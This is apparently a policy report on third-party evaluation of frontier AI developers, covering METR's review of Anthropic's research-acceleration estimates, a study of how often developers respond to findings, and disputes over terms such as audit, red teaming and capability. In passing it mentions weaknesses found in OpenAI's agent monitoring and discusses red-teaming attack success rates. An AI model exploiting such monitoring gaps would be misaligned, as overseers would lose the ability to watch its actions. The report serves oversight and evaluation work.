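By August, Anthropic's claim had changed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than two times plausible.

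METR used the private report's data to calculate a more exact figure, 1.97, for one of the measures that Anthropic watches for early signs of acceleration. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe this same number. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A reader might reasonably take "less than two" to mean 1.3, for example.

Such choices matter when a company has promised to act at a certain level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further, saying that under Anthropic's own safety framework, the company appeared to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in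 Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR published its own estimate in November, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, METR estimated that the later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

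That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in METR's choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the main finding significant. Most of the METR team, which also had evidence it couldn't publish, agreed. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

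METR's "twice as fast" in November and Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" in August measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up its research. METR estimated how much faster the models are improving, whatever the reason. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. By that rough calculation, METR's estimate of AI's contribution is also less than double.

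Anthropic's employees gave a third figure, estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company wouldn't necessarily move 12 times faster. Suppose a project's time is 55% writing code and 45% waiting for training runs. If coding becomes 12 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project gets only about 2 times faster.

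Part of the difference was due to timing. Anthropic's August report covered models up to mid-July, while METR's evidence continued to late October. The delay between the cut-off date of Anthropic's report and its publication was much shorter, but Mowshowitz commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it now seemed quite long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close to METR's finding, but AP left out that METR's finding was limited to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that somebody can grade. METR was much less sure how far the gains extended to open-ended work.

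Anthropic largely accepted the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended Anthropic's redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that subject, so the two had no finding to disagree about.

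### How often do developers respond?

METR had Anthropic's attention, and could discuss its draft with the people who had written the report. Many assessors publish a finding and then have to wait and see whether the developer does anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is an attempt to count how often a public response follows. The researchers worked through several steps:

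1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They kept 211 "trackable" findings. Each was an unfavourable result from an actual test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognize.
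3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 of the findings met.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

Only 25 findings had such a response. The other 154, or 86.0%, did not.

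The second step removed more than four-fifths of the findings. Some of these would have been favourable or too general to attribute to one company. Others may have dealt with harms that safety frameworks seldom cover, such as biased hiring advice. The 86% therefore measures how companies respond to risks they have said they care about, which makes the findings harder for them to dismiss as irrelevant. Most of METR's objections to the February survey would probably not have qualified either, because they concerned the quality of Anthropic's argument rather than a hazard METR had found in a model.

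The researchers also looked for signs that policymakers had used the findings. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%) and binding action in one case. Uptake was low partly because, for most of the period, few officials had powers designed for frontier AI. California's law and the EU's enforcement powers took effect only in 2026.

### Could the companies have fixed the problems quietly?

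A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the fault. The study would then count a successful fix as no response. OpenAI's quick fix of the weak safeguard that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra shows how easily this could happen. The case came too late for the study, but under its rules the fix would count only if OpenAI itself had publicly described the change and linked it to SecureBio's finding.

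Companies can have good reasons to keep quiet. A detailed account of a repair may help attackers find similar weaknesses. The company's own staff may have found the fault first, so crediting an outsider would be misleading. Or replacing the whole model may remove the fault without anybody having worked on it.

If developers had fixed half of the 154 problems without a public record that met the study's definition, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant findings. For the true response rate to be 90%, they would have to have fixed about 137 of the 154, or 89%, in this way. Nobody knows how many they did fix. The study is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted, but much weaker evidence that companies usually do nothing.

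The study could also be too generous to the companies, because a company can describe a repair and credit the assessor even if the repair doesn't work. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's agent monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hadn't verified this.

Another problem with counting only repairs is that the study records no response even when a company investigates a finding and publishes good evidence that the risk is small. Some of the 154 findings may have deserved an explanation rather than a new safeguard. But a company that has a good explanation can publish it, and an assessor can then reply.

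Repeating the original tests would be a better way to find out what happened. Researchers could randomly sample 50 of the 154 findings and rerun those tests on each company's current models. Any repair had not worked if a model still failed, while a pass would mean that something had changed, though the researchers might not learn whether the company had fixed the fault deliberately. They would need access to the same kind of system as before, which may be impossible where the original assessors had a special version of the model.

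Assessors can also record the developer's response themselves. By comparing the two versions of METR's February review, readers can see which errors Anthropic was expected to correct and which objections remained. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments together with OpenAI's follow-up. METR needed the developer's cooperation for both records, but neither developer had to reveal a dangerous weakness.

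### What do other industries do after a bad finding?

The Belfer Center researchers compared outside AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers would respond more consistently if AI had formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, as those industries do. American practice offers an example of each:

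- Access (energy): the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.
- Response (drugs): when inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list faults at a factory, the company normally has 15 working days to reply before the agency decides whether to send a formal warning.
- Repair (food): if a company refuses to withdraw food that is likely to cause serious illness or death, the FDA can order a recall.
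- Verification (finance): the board that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year. It publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to its satisfaction by then.
- Follow-up (transport): the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its safety recommendations and tracks what happens to each one.

Most of these bodies have legal powers that METR and SecureBio lack. The transport board is closer to an AI evaluator, because it investigates accidents but can't force anyone to follow its advice. But when it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Under a similar rule for AI, a study like Casper's could count the refusals and read the reasons for them, rather than having to treat silence as a result.

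The rule for audit firms comes closest to solving the problem of quiet repairs. An AI version might give OpenAI three months to fix a weakness in its monitoring before METR tested the system again, and METR would publish the details only if the weakness remained. OpenAI could keep the weakness secret while it was dangerous, and the public would know that someone outside the company had checked the repair. But METR would need a right to retest, which its current agreements don't guarantee for every finding.

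At present, the developer mostly decides whether a second look takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, with Anthropic's agreement.

The power to order a repair would be harder to transfer to AI. A food inspector and a factory owner may argue about how salmonella got into a batch, but they agree that it shouldn't be there and agree on how to test for it. In February, METR and Anthropic disagreed about both the threshold and the method, and six of METR's nine objections were about method. A regulator with the power to order changes would first have had to decide who was right. A duty to reply would only have required Anthropic to state publicly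 whether it thought an answer of "less than 50%" could support a claim of very low risk, and if so, why.

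## Which words mean different things to different groups?

METR and Anthropic argued about whether "less than two" fairly described 1.97, but both knew the number. Most people who hear about an assessment get only the description, and they may misunderstand it if it contains a word such as "audit" or "capability" that they use differently from the assessor.

### Audit

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as "a systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified person examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims. The auditor then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing a frontier developer requires deep access to non-public information.

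METR became known for measuring what models can do, a narrower task than auditing, but it acknowledged "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor or planned to become one. It said it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. It described its work as running evaluations itself and helping governments or other auditors use the tests it designs.

This misunderstanding is documented, although METR didn't identify who was confused or whether it had harmed anyone's decisions. It could lead to a bad decision if, for example, a hospital read about METR's "audit" of GPT-5.6 Sol and thought METR had approved OpenAI's safety practices, when METR had evaluated one model.

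METR's newer work is harder to label. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it checked the company's claims against non-public evidence, which is a large part of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. Three METR staff contributed to their paper. The White House Accord may add to the confusion, because a company could meet its requirement for an "auditor or evaluator" by hiring a group that doesn't consider itself an auditor.

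Even a full audit may guarantee less than people think. The public may believe it guarantees that there is no fraud, for example, but auditors have a more limited task. Brundage and colleagues call this difference the "expectations gap."

### Independent

Nearly everyone wants assessors to be independent, but groups define independence differently. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence". Dave and colleagues see a possible conflict of interest when evaluators are "paid by, or selling services to, the providers they evaluate". Under the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, an evaluator may charge the developer for its work, within limits, while METR accepts no money from developers.

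If the developer of the fictional model Heron paid a firm $500,000 to test it, the firm could call itself independent under the Forum's conditions. Under the California report's categories, the firm would be a second party because the developer hired it. A reader who assumes that "independent" means unpaid would wrongly conclude that the developer hadn't paid the firm, even though nobody had lied.

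"Independent" can also cover working conditions. Dave and colleagues note that the Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation include access to the model and rules on payment and on when an evaluator should step aside. An academic with an ordinary account might have no ties to the developer but still lack the required access. Under the Accord, by contrast, "independent" may mean little more than "from another organization". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators.

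FrontierMath comes closest to a documented misunderstanding here. People treated the benchmark as independent of OpenAI because they didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it, so a clearer definition of "independent" wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

### Red teaming

In computer security, a red team tries to break into an organization as a real attacker would. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, one participant said this older work required more physical and hardware expertise than red teaming generative AI. A bank's security chief who hears that a developer has "red teamed" its model might therefore assume somebody tried to steal the model's files, when the testers may only have typed harmful requests into a chat window.

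The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as evaluators "searching for vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Under this definition, the team's job is to find problems, so a list of examples is a good result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Other teams report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, and people may then use these rates to rank models.

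Ranking models by attack success rate requires agreement on what counts as a success. Suppose two teams read two models' responses to the same 500 harmful requests. Model A answers 50 of the requests, but only 10 of its answers would help a criminal. Model B answers 30, and 20 of its answers would help. A team that counts every answer as a successful attack reports 10% for A and 6% for B, so B looks safer. A team that counts only answers that would help a criminal reports 2% for A and 4% for B, so A looks safer.

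*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same answers, and in one comparison the choice of method changed which model appeared more robust. The study covered only two models and two kinds of attack, so it can't show how common such reversals are. It also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or tools without stating them. Readers of those papers can't easily tell whether their attack success rates are comparable.

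A reader also can't tell from the term how thorough the testing was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

### Assessment and evaluation

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broadest term and divide it into evaluation, which analyses the properties of a system or company, and verification, which checks a specific claim. NIST, following engineering usage, places verification inside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models* lists auditing as one method of evaluating and testing models, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation as one part of an auditor's work.

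Reuel and colleagues chose the term social impact "evaluations" over "assessment" to match usage in computer science and AI governance. They define evaluation as "the systematic assessment of model behavior in context", but their seven subjects include the working conditions of data labellers, which are not model behaviour.

To a town planner, a social impact assessment is a study of how a project such as a new road would affect the people who live near it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how somebody uses a model, and they state this scope clearly. A planner therefore couldn't use their study to learn what chatbots do to a community.

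The short form "evals" has an even less certain meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that organizations use it differently and that in industry it most often means benchmarks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use it to mean the search for extreme and dangerous capabilities. "Heron did well on its evals" could therefore be good news if Heron scored high on a coding benchmark, or a warning if it scored high on a test of bioweapons knowledge. In either case, researchers may never have studied how the model affects its users.

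These ambiguities could easily mislead a legislator, but none of the public disputes between assessors and developers in 2026 seems to have depended on them.

### Foundation model, general-purpose AI and frontier model

The Ada Lovelace Institute treats "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" as names for the same technology, though it notes that the definitions are only "similar and sometimes overlapping". Reuel and colleagues use "foundation model" more narrowly, including models trained to follow instructions but excluding those fine-tuned for a particular use. A hospital's version of Heron fine-tuned to summarize patients' records therefore wouldn't count.

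"Frontier model" varies more, because its definitions use different measures. Brundage and colleagues compare a model's general performance with the best available, so a model eventually drops out of the category. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use the amount of computing used in training, which is fixed once training ends. The federal government takes a third approach in a June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".

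Three invented models show how far apart these definitions are:

| Model | Brundage and colleagues | State laws | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Frontier | Frontier | Depends on its cyber abilities |
| General model two years behind the best, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Not frontier | Frontier | Depends on its cyber abilities |
| Small model specialized in hacking, trained with 10^24 operations | Not frontier | Not frontier | Possibly covered |

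The developer of the hacking model could truthfully tell New York that it had no frontier model and tell the NSA that it might have one. Lawyers can handle this because each text has its own definition. But a journalist who reports that a company "has no frontier models" may mislead readers, and nobody outside the government can check whether a model falls into the federal category while the benchmark is secret.

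### The renaming of AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

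Until Congress adopts another definition, "super intelligence" (SI) means whatever federal law already calls AI. That includes any machine-based system that can pursue people's objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so a spam filter probably qualifies. But the president chose what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls "an existing term of art". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the AI industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

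In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The scope of such a ban depends on whose definition is used. The industry uses the word for machines that outthink people in nearly every field, while the federal definition is broad enough to include spam filters.

Giella calls the change confusing and gives examples from federal websites. A State Department page describes an economic security programme as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about SI, six of the 12 listed projects include the term "AI". These examples show that agencies use the terms inconsistently, but not that anyone was confused. Some of the projects have "AI" in their names, which an agency might reasonably leave unchanged.

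Other officials understood the order but rejected it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve SI for models that have reached or nearly reached the "high bar" of superintelligence.

### Capability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

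On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all four tries at every question in a family, or 16 correct answers out of 16. These models averaged 86% on that measure. When one correct answer out of 16 was enough, all five scored 100%.

A single family of four questions shows how these figures can differ so much. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right on all six tries and the fourth right on five of the six. That is 23 correct answers out of 24, or about 96%. To measure consistency, the researchers calculate the chance that four tries drawn at random for each question are all correct. That happens only if the one wrong answer is among the two tries left out, so the chance is two in six, or about 33%. The chance of at least one correct answer is 100%.

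All three figures accurately describe what the model "can" do with the same questions. A criminal who can recognize a good answer needs only one, so an assessor who studies dangerous abilities has reason to report the 100%. A warehouse manager who lets the model count stock unsupervised should care about the 33%. Benchmark reports usually lead with single-try accuracy, which can make two models look closer than they would seem in daily use. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

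"Can't" is ambiguous too. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Most people would describe only the first kind as something the model can't do. Consistency also depends on how much reasoning the user pays for. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63% at its low reasoning setting and 81% at its high one.

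Assessors also disagree about how to score refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, which reduced Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67% to 63%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology score. Each choice suits its purpose. A model that refuses to count coffee mugs is no use to the person asking, but a model may know a great deal about a virus it refuses to discuss.

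The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% measures reliability on known weak spots rather than on easy questions in general. Human testers were right 91% of the time on the original question in each family, but each person answered it only once, so there is no matching figure for people. Kelly and colleagues make a good case that a single score hides inconsistency, but they didn't study whether buyers misread the scores.

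### Misunderstandings and real disagreements

One way to tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement is to replace the disputed word with what each side means by it. If the dispute disappears, it was a misunderstanding. The confusion about METR was a misunderstanding, because a plain account of what METR had done was enough to correct it.

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees may have involved another misunderstanding. Five gave less reassuring answers, and one reason the company gave was that people had a different threshold in mind. AP's report on how fast Anthropic was developing AI was a different kind of miscommunication, because it left out that METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks.

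Other disputes would continue even if everyone defined their terms. METR had disclosed the social ties that Gyges criticized, and the argument was about how many such ties an independent evaluator can have. METR also knew exactly what Anthropic meant by full automation of research, and thought it was too high a threshold. In the COMPAS case, ProPublica and the tool's developer each had a clear definition of fairness, but those definitions could not settle which one should matter more to a court.

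The quarrel between Apollo and OpenAI over access is harder to classify. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was vague, but the terms announced in November were more specific. The two sides may have understood those terms differently when they made the agreement, or they may have agreed on the meaning but later disagreed about how soon OpenAI had to provide everything. An outsider would need to read their correspondence to know which.

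## Would shared definitions reduce the disagreement?

In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed that NIST set up a working group to write a list of key definitions for assessing foundation models. They thought the differences between the four schools they described were getting in the way of useful discussion, and that agreed terms would help people communicate. The group would also collect comments from interested parties and write a vision and a roadmap for the field.

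The group would consider every stage of a model's development, from its first training through fine-tuning to anything the developer adds after release. For example, an assessor who writes that the fictional model Heron "can't" search the web may be right on release day but wrong six months later, when the developer gives it a browser. A good definition of "capability" would require the assessor to specify which version of Heron they mean.

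Gruetzemacher and colleagues made two other proposals. They wanted legislators to fund stronger institutions, including a national centre with a computing cluster cut off from the internet, where academics could study developers' models without exposing them to theft. They also wanted researchers to work on practical questions that regulators will face, such as what to do when fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. They offered all this as a starting point for discussion and invited criticism. Their very short paper doesn't describe any decision that went wrong because somebody misunderstood a term.

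### NIST's unfinished standard

The nearest thing to the proposed list is a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards committee. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines it. NIST plans to define at least testing, evaluation, verification and validation, along with the validity of a method (whether it measures what it should) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). It wants these terms to match their use outside AI, and mentions red teaming as one that often doesn't. It would not try to resolve harmless ambiguities, such as "test data", which has its own meaning in machine learning but is usually clear from context.

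The standard is for any organization that tests an AI system, in any industry, but nobody can use it yet. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, said in the slides for *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the group was still turning its outlines into concrete text. The project's page, which NIST updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only an outline for this standard. NIST also considered a separate project to map the terms for AI designs, processes and actors, but didn't choose it for the pilot.

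NIST released a different zero draft first. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes its templates for telling the public about datasets and models. NIST has therefore made more progress on what developers should disclose than on defining assessors' terms.

Even a finished text might change. NIST intends to send it to the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If the international body takes it up, NIST will have no more say over the final wording than any other contributor.

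The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, welcomed the outline but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted such models with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. An assessor can list what might go wrong with that program because it takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, but nobody can write such a list for Heron.

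The Forum also noticed that the outline mentions both models and systems without defining either. The difference matters for results such as SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The early variant's 2.1% refusal rate without the outer filters roughly described the model, while the 100% rate with all safeguards on described the system. A standard that confused the two could make either figure look like an error.

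### The International Network's best practices

In July 2026 the testing institutes of nine countries and the EU, working together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It covers tests that software can mark, and assumes the evaluator is using a test somebody else wrote. It advises evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find the best each model can do.

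The Network's guide defines 27 terms, and some of its definitions conflict with NIST's. In NIST's outline, evaluation is the broad activity and testing is one way of doing it. In the guide, an evaluation is a single set of tasks, and a "testing run" consists of several evaluations. The United States belongs to the Network, and the guide builds on an earlier NIST draft about benchmarks. In that draft, NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the guide calls "capability elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

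Neither difference has to confuse a careful reader, because the guide mentions the other name and notes in a footnote that many people use "evaluation" and "benchmark" differently. A note like this takes one sentence and lets people keep using their own terms.

The guide is for people fairly new to this work. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute AISI, predicts that agreement between the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. But the guide leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. The disputes between METR and Anthropic, and between Apollo and OpenAI, were mostly about these subjects or about access. The Network plans to cover agents next.

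### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took a different approach in June. They belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits. After reviewing 52 papers and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff, they built a website that gathers published results and puts them into a common format. They don't try to settle what "evaluation" or "capability" means. They define where a score belongs, using five levels:

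- Family: a group of related benchmarks.
- Composite: an index that combines several benchmarks, if the score is part of one.
- Benchmark: the particular test.
- Split: a part of the test, such as its algebra questions.
- Metric: the scoring rule.

For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in the MATH-500 benchmark, as the firm Artificial Analysis reported it. Each card also shows whether the result includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether other people's scores differ. The cards provide technical details for researchers and a plain-language summary for policy staff, but they don't give grades.

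The team applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Counting each model's result on one measure as a case, at least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

Organizations also rarely checked one another's scores. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organizations had published scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold, even though the organizations agreed on the test's name and scoring rule.

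The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the team looked for. That figure probably understates how well benchmark designers document their work, because the software may have missed details that some of them published. Much of the information comes from separate benchmark cards, and the team had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

### A card for Heron

Suppose Heron's developer announces that Heron scores 78% "at accounting", while a university reports 69%. Both used LedgerBench, an invented benchmark. A simplified card might look like this:

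| Entry | Developer's result | University's result |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Accounting tests | Accounting tests |
| Composite | None | None |
| Benchmark | LedgerBench | LedgerBench |
| Split | Reconciling two sets of books | Reconciling two sets of books |
| Metric | Accuracy on one try | Accuracy on one try |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Reported by | First party | Third party |
| Temperature (how random the answers are) | Not stated | 0 |
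| Longest answer allowed | Not stated | 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words |
| Can others repeat it? | Two basic settings missing | No basic setting missing |
| Do the scores agree? | No, they differ by 0.09 | No, they differ by 0.09 |
| Documentation of the benchmark | 14 of 28 fields | 14 of 28 fields |

A reader can now see that "at accounting" meant reconciling books, and that the two scores should measure the same thing. The missing settings may explain why the scores differ. If the developer allowed much longer answers, the university's limit may have cut Heron off before it finished the hardest reconciliations. Without the card, the reader might have suspected the developer of cheating or the university of incompetence.

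Now suppose a consultancy reports that Heron solves 95% of the same tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. The card would list this result separately from the university's 69% because it uses a different metric, and both figures could be right.

The card doesn't show whether LedgerBench resembles an accounting firm's own books, or whether 78% is good enough for the firm. It can also raise a false alarm, because it uses the same 5% threshold for a test with 50 questions as for one with 5,000, and scores on smaller tests vary more by chance. And the "third party" label is self-reported. A contractor paid by Heron's developer could choose it in good faith, since organizations disagree about whether contractors count as third parties.

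### Testing the argument

The case for a common vocabulary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers, assessors and regulators use important words in different senses.
2. These differences cause much of the disagreement about assessments.
3. If NIST published definitions, people would adopt them and understand them in the same way.
4. So definitions from NIST would remove much of the disagreement.

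Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted definitions to make communication more effective, which could happen even if the disagreements remained. The stronger claim, that shared definitions would reduce the disagreements, is still worth testing because, if true, it would justify putting definitions ahead of other reforms.

There is plenty of evidence that assessors use words such as "audit", "independent" and "frontier model" differently, but much weaker evidence that this causes their disagreements. Only one of METR's nine objections to Anthropic's February claim about automated research came from a definition, and most were about method.

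Public disputes are a biased sample, though. The experts at METR and Anthropic noticed exactly where they differed, but a hospital manager who wrongly believes that METR audited OpenAI has no reason to complain, so the mistake never becomes a dispute. Confusion about terms could be common among people who buy or regulate AI and still rarely show up in public. To find out, researchers could give the same assessment report to 200 hospital managers, add a page of definitions to half the copies, and ask everyone what the assessors had checked. If both groups made the same mistakes, a NIST glossary probably wouldn't help much.

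The third premise also looks doubtful, given that the Network's guide and NIST's outline use "evaluation" differently. NIST doesn't even use one vocabulary across its own work. In its report on the ARIA testing pilot, NIST (2025) limits the glossary to "the scope of this document". It defines an "application" as a generative AI system that NIST has been given access to test, which suits that report but would be very odd elsewhere. People who write for a particular purpose will probably keep defining words to suit it, but they can, as the Network did, say how they use a word and who uses it differently.

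### Is the field too young?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study of foundation models "pre-paradigmatic", a term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used for a field whose members don't yet agree on its basic questions and methods. They accept that such a field needs competing approaches. Similarly, NIST keeps specific methods out of its standard because it thinks AI is changing too fast.

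An early definition could do damage. Suppose a working group had defined a model's "capability" in 2024 as its average accuracy on a single try. Researchers could still have studied consistency, as Kelly and colleagues did in 2026, but buyers and lawmakers might already have written the average into contracts and regulations. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly on one try, but gets some of those wrong whenever someone repeats them, would have met the requirement.

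Security researchers share a vocabulary, even though their field is changing just as quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published in November, names and sorts the ways people attack AI systems and the defences against them. NIST had already revised the document before this edition, so an outdated term needn't stay in it for long. Laws are harder to revise. If a legislature copies a definition into a statute, the old wording stays in force until the legislature changes it.

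The objection is most convincing for words that contain a judgement, such as "capable", "safe" and "independent", because defining any of them partly determines who passes. Calling one question in a benchmark a "test item" commits nobody to a theory, and an agreed name saves time. A sensible working group could start with neutral terms like this and leave the judgement words open. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* suggests another way to avoid premature definitions. It breaks an evaluation into its parts, so that people can compare two evaluations without first agreeing on what every evaluation should be.

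### Who would write the definitions?

NIST doesn't fully control its own vocabulary, so it is a less neutral host than it looks. After President Trump's order of September 2026, it began to replace "AI" with "SI", for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, uses the new term and calls the testing centre CAISSI instead of CAISI. Giella reports that Trump has described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy". A new name needn't affect what NIST measures, but an order to leave discrimination out of its definition of "harm" would.

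Companies would also have a lot of influence. The Frontier Model Forum recommended that NIST's guidance draw on the Forum's own technical reports. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the zero drafts as a route to voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise" (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*). Developers know more than anyone else about how to test their models, but they can also afford to send people to years of committee meetings, unlike most data labellers or rejected job applicants.

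A definition can favour one side without anyone noticing. The Forum wants evaluators to consider "marginal risk" in many cases, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus with a search engine, and a 5% chance with either Heron or a rival model already on sale. Heron adds four percentage points of risk compared with the search engine, but none compared with the rival. The second comparison fairly describes how much Heron's release changes the situation, but if regulators always used it, every developer after the first could release an equally dangerous model and report no added risk.

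NIST's process gives critics such as Hugging Face some protection, because it accepts comments from anyone and puts them on the public record. And without shared definitions, a company that announces an "independent audit" can decide for itself what "independent" and "audit" mean, as it can today.

### Conflicts over money, access and priorities

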